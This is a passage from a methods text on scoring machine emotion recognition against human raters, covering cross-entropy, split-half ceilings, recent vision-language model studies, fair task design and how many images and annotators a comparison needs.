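The two measures can give different results. Suppose two faces both have a mean anger rating of 0.5, but raters differ widely on the first (a beta distribution with both parameters at 2) and mostly agree on the second (both at 20). An algorithm that outputs 0.7 is 0.2 away from the mean on each. However, about 25 per cent of raters would give the first face that rating and about 10 per cent the second, so the penalties are 1.4 and 2.3 with natural logarithms. The penalty is larger for missing a clear expression than for missing an ambiguous one.

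Cross-entropy is also the better measure when raters are sharply divided. If half of them see no anger and half see extreme anger, an algorithm that answers 0.5 matches the mean perfectly but gives a rating that nobody chose. On either measure, an algorithm that always answered "not at all" could do well on the rarer emotions, because raters most often marked an emotion as absent. Its score should therefore be included as a baseline. The meaning of an algorithm's output also matters, because many programs give the probability that a face is happy, which can be 0.99 for a faint but unmistakable smile, while the raters judged how happy the face looked.

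Bryant and colleagues concluded that five or six annotators per face are enough, compared with the 40 that an earlier project had used to build graded scores from single choices. This is plausible because a rating of every emotion carries more information than one label. A researcher could also use their cross-entropy to score a person, by fitting the curve to eight of the nine raters and scoring the ninth.

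### Split-half ceilings for graded ratings

When many people rate each image, researchers often compare the machine's ratings with the average human rating. To measure how reliable that average is, they split the raters at random into two halves, average each half's ratings for every image, and correlate the two sets of averages. They usually repeat this with many random splits.

Each half has only half the raters, so the correlation r understates how reliable the whole panel is. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

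reliability of the whole panel = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

For example, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) had people rate how artificial 320 generated faces looked. The split-half correlation was 0.70, or 0.83 after correction. By the square-root rule used for AffectNet, a machine that perfectly predicted what raters see on average would correlate with this panel's ratings at about √0.83, or 0.91, so the uncorrected 0.70 is far too low to serve as a ceiling.

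In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) used a split-half ceiling to judge vision-language models on three collections of emotional pictures. Most of these pictures show scenes, animals, objects or landscapes, and the ratings describe how viewers feel when looking at them. The results illustrate the method but do not show how well the models recognize facial expressions.

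Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, reached over 98 per cent of the ceiling for valence on the generated pictures and about 90 per cent on the older photographs of the International Affective Picture System (IAPS). For arousal, it reached only 56 to 68 per cent. The last two columns below apply the correction, which Nowicki and colleagues did not use.

| | Split-half correlation | Model's correlation | Share of split-half figure | Corrected ceiling | Share of corrected ceiling |
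|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feeling, generated pictures | 0.98 | 0.97 | 99% | 0.99 | 97% |
| Valence, IAPS | 0.97 | 0.87 | 90% | 0.99 | 88% |
| Arousal, generated pictures | 0.69 | 0.39 | 56% | 0.90 | 43% |
| Arousal, IAPS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% | 0.96 | 61% |

A perfect model could exceed the split-half correlation, because both halves are noisy and the model would not be. The correlation is therefore not the upper limit that Nowicki and colleagues say it is. Correcting for this hardly changes the valence results but widens the gap on arousal. The corrected figures support the paper's conclusion that this gap is a real weakness of the model and not just noise in the ratings.

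The weakness varies in size between models. A small version of InternVL 3.5 had a correlation of 0.56 with people's arousal ratings of the generated pictures, compared with 0.39 for Gemini, although it did worse than Gemini on average across the scales.

A model can also fall far short of this ceiling and still do better than one person. Each half of the panel for the generated pictures had about 30 raters. If averages over 30 people correlate at only 0.69, the formula run backwards implies a correlation of about 0.07 between two individuals' arousal ratings. It also implies a correlation of about 0.24 between one individual's ratings and the whole panel's average, which is lower than Gemini's 0.39. The estimate is probably too low for a real person, because it treats a habit of choosing high numbers as noise, which does not affect the correlation if the person rates every picture.

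### A thousand people and 1,440 generated faces

Tae, Park and Choi, in *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, compared six vision-language models with a much larger human panel, using images of faces. They generated 240 neutral faces and used image-editing software to give each five other expressions (angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad). A thousand Korean adults each rated 72 of the 1,440 images for valence, arousal and naturalness on nine-point scales, so every image had 50 ratings. The work is still a draft, and a Korean version, *시각-언어 모델은 인간 감정 평정자를 대체할 수 있는가?* (2026), was in its tenth revision in April 2026. Some figures in the English abstract differ from those in the tables. The figures below come from the tables.

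The models' valence ratings had correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 with people's average ratings, so they put the faces in nearly the right order. But the models rated unpleasant faces as more unpleasant and pleasant faces as more pleasant than people did. A typical participant's valence rating was 1.08 points away from the average of the other participants. The models were between 1.4 and 1.8 points away from the participants' average, so all six did worse than a typical participant. On arousal, the typical participant was 1.21 points away, and the smallest Gemma 3 model was closer, at 1.14.

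The models also named the expression on each face, and between 61 per cent (LLaMA 3.2) and 87 per cent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of their answers were right. An answer counted as right if it matched the expression that the software was set to produce. There are no human scores to compare with these, because the participants never named an expression.

This matters most for sad faces. The models recognised only 9 to 58 per cent of them and mostly called the others neutral. Tae and colleagues argue that poor images can't explain the low scores, since people rated the sad faces as more natural than the angry, disgusted or fearful ones. However, a face that the software had barely changed would also look natural, and most people might call it neutral too. Asking fifty people to label the sad faces, choosing from the models' six labels, would show whether they do.

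### Giving people and machines the same task

The scoring methods above are fair only if people and machines do the same task. Both should be given the same images at the same size and with the same cropping. AffectNet's annotators, for example, saw more of each picture than machines are usually given.

Refusals can also change which images a model is scored on. In the tests by Nowicki and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to process 58 of the 692 IAPS pictures, mostly for nudity or gore, and scored 66.9 on the rest. Gemini 3 Flash refused none and scored 68.5, a lead of 1.6 points. On the 634 pictures that both models processed, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.8, and its lead grew to 4.9 points. The refused pictures were harder than average, so leaving them out raised the older model's score.

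People and machines also need the same label list and the same instructions. *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI* (Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow, 2025) gave models the instructions that human raters had received in an earlier study of how people judge character from faces. Tae and colleagues, by contrast, had each model name the expression first, then gave it that answer again when asking it to rate valence and arousal. The human raters gave their ratings without naming an expression.

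Small differences in wording may matter less. Nowicki and colleagues tried thirteen variations of their rating prompt on two models, and the average correlation with people's ratings changed by at most 0.027. This may not hold for every prompt, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on EmoNet-Face depended heavily on which prompt it received.

Practice and feedback can help people or machines, as they did on FER2013, and a few examples can change a result. Calderon and colleagues tested models on text summaries. None passed without examples, but two passed after seeing four items with people's majority ratings. People should get the same examples as the machine, or the machine should get none.

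Viewing time matters because a person who sees a face for a fifth of a second can't look again, while a program can process the image for as long as it needs. Unless the study is about quick impressions, people should be able to look at each face for as long as they want.

The machine and the human should also get the same number of attempts. Nowicki and colleagues averaged 50 answers from each model for every rating, about as many as there were human raters. It is reasonable to compare that average with a panel's average, but comparing it with one person's single rating would put the person at a disadvantage. People are also at a disadvantage when researchers try several prompts and report the machine's best score but the average score for people.

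### How many images and people a comparison needs

Suppose that one judge is right on 80 per cent of faces and another on 85 per cent. If both judge the same images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right help to tell them apart. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about

number of images = 7.85 × (share of images that only one judge gets right) ÷ (difference in accuracy)²

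| How far their mistakes overlap | Only one judge right | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all related | 29% | about 910 |
| Moderate overlap | 15% | about 470 |
| Strong overlap | 10% | about 310 |

If the two judges see different images, each needs about 900. Detecting a difference of one point instead of five would take roughly 25 times as many images with the same overlap. This is consistent with results from Nowicki and colleagues, in which gaps of 3.7 and 3.8 points were statistically significant on 504 images shared by all the models, but a gap of one point was not.

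To compare a machine with people in general, a study also needs enough annotators. In Albanie and Vedaldi's test on FER2013, annotators' scores had a standard deviation of 8 points. With that much variation, a study needs about (2.8 × 8 ÷ 5)², or 20, people to detect a five-point difference between a machine and the average person, and more if the image set is small. With three people, the minimum for the alternative annotator test, the human average has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a machine that beat those three by five points might well score below another three.
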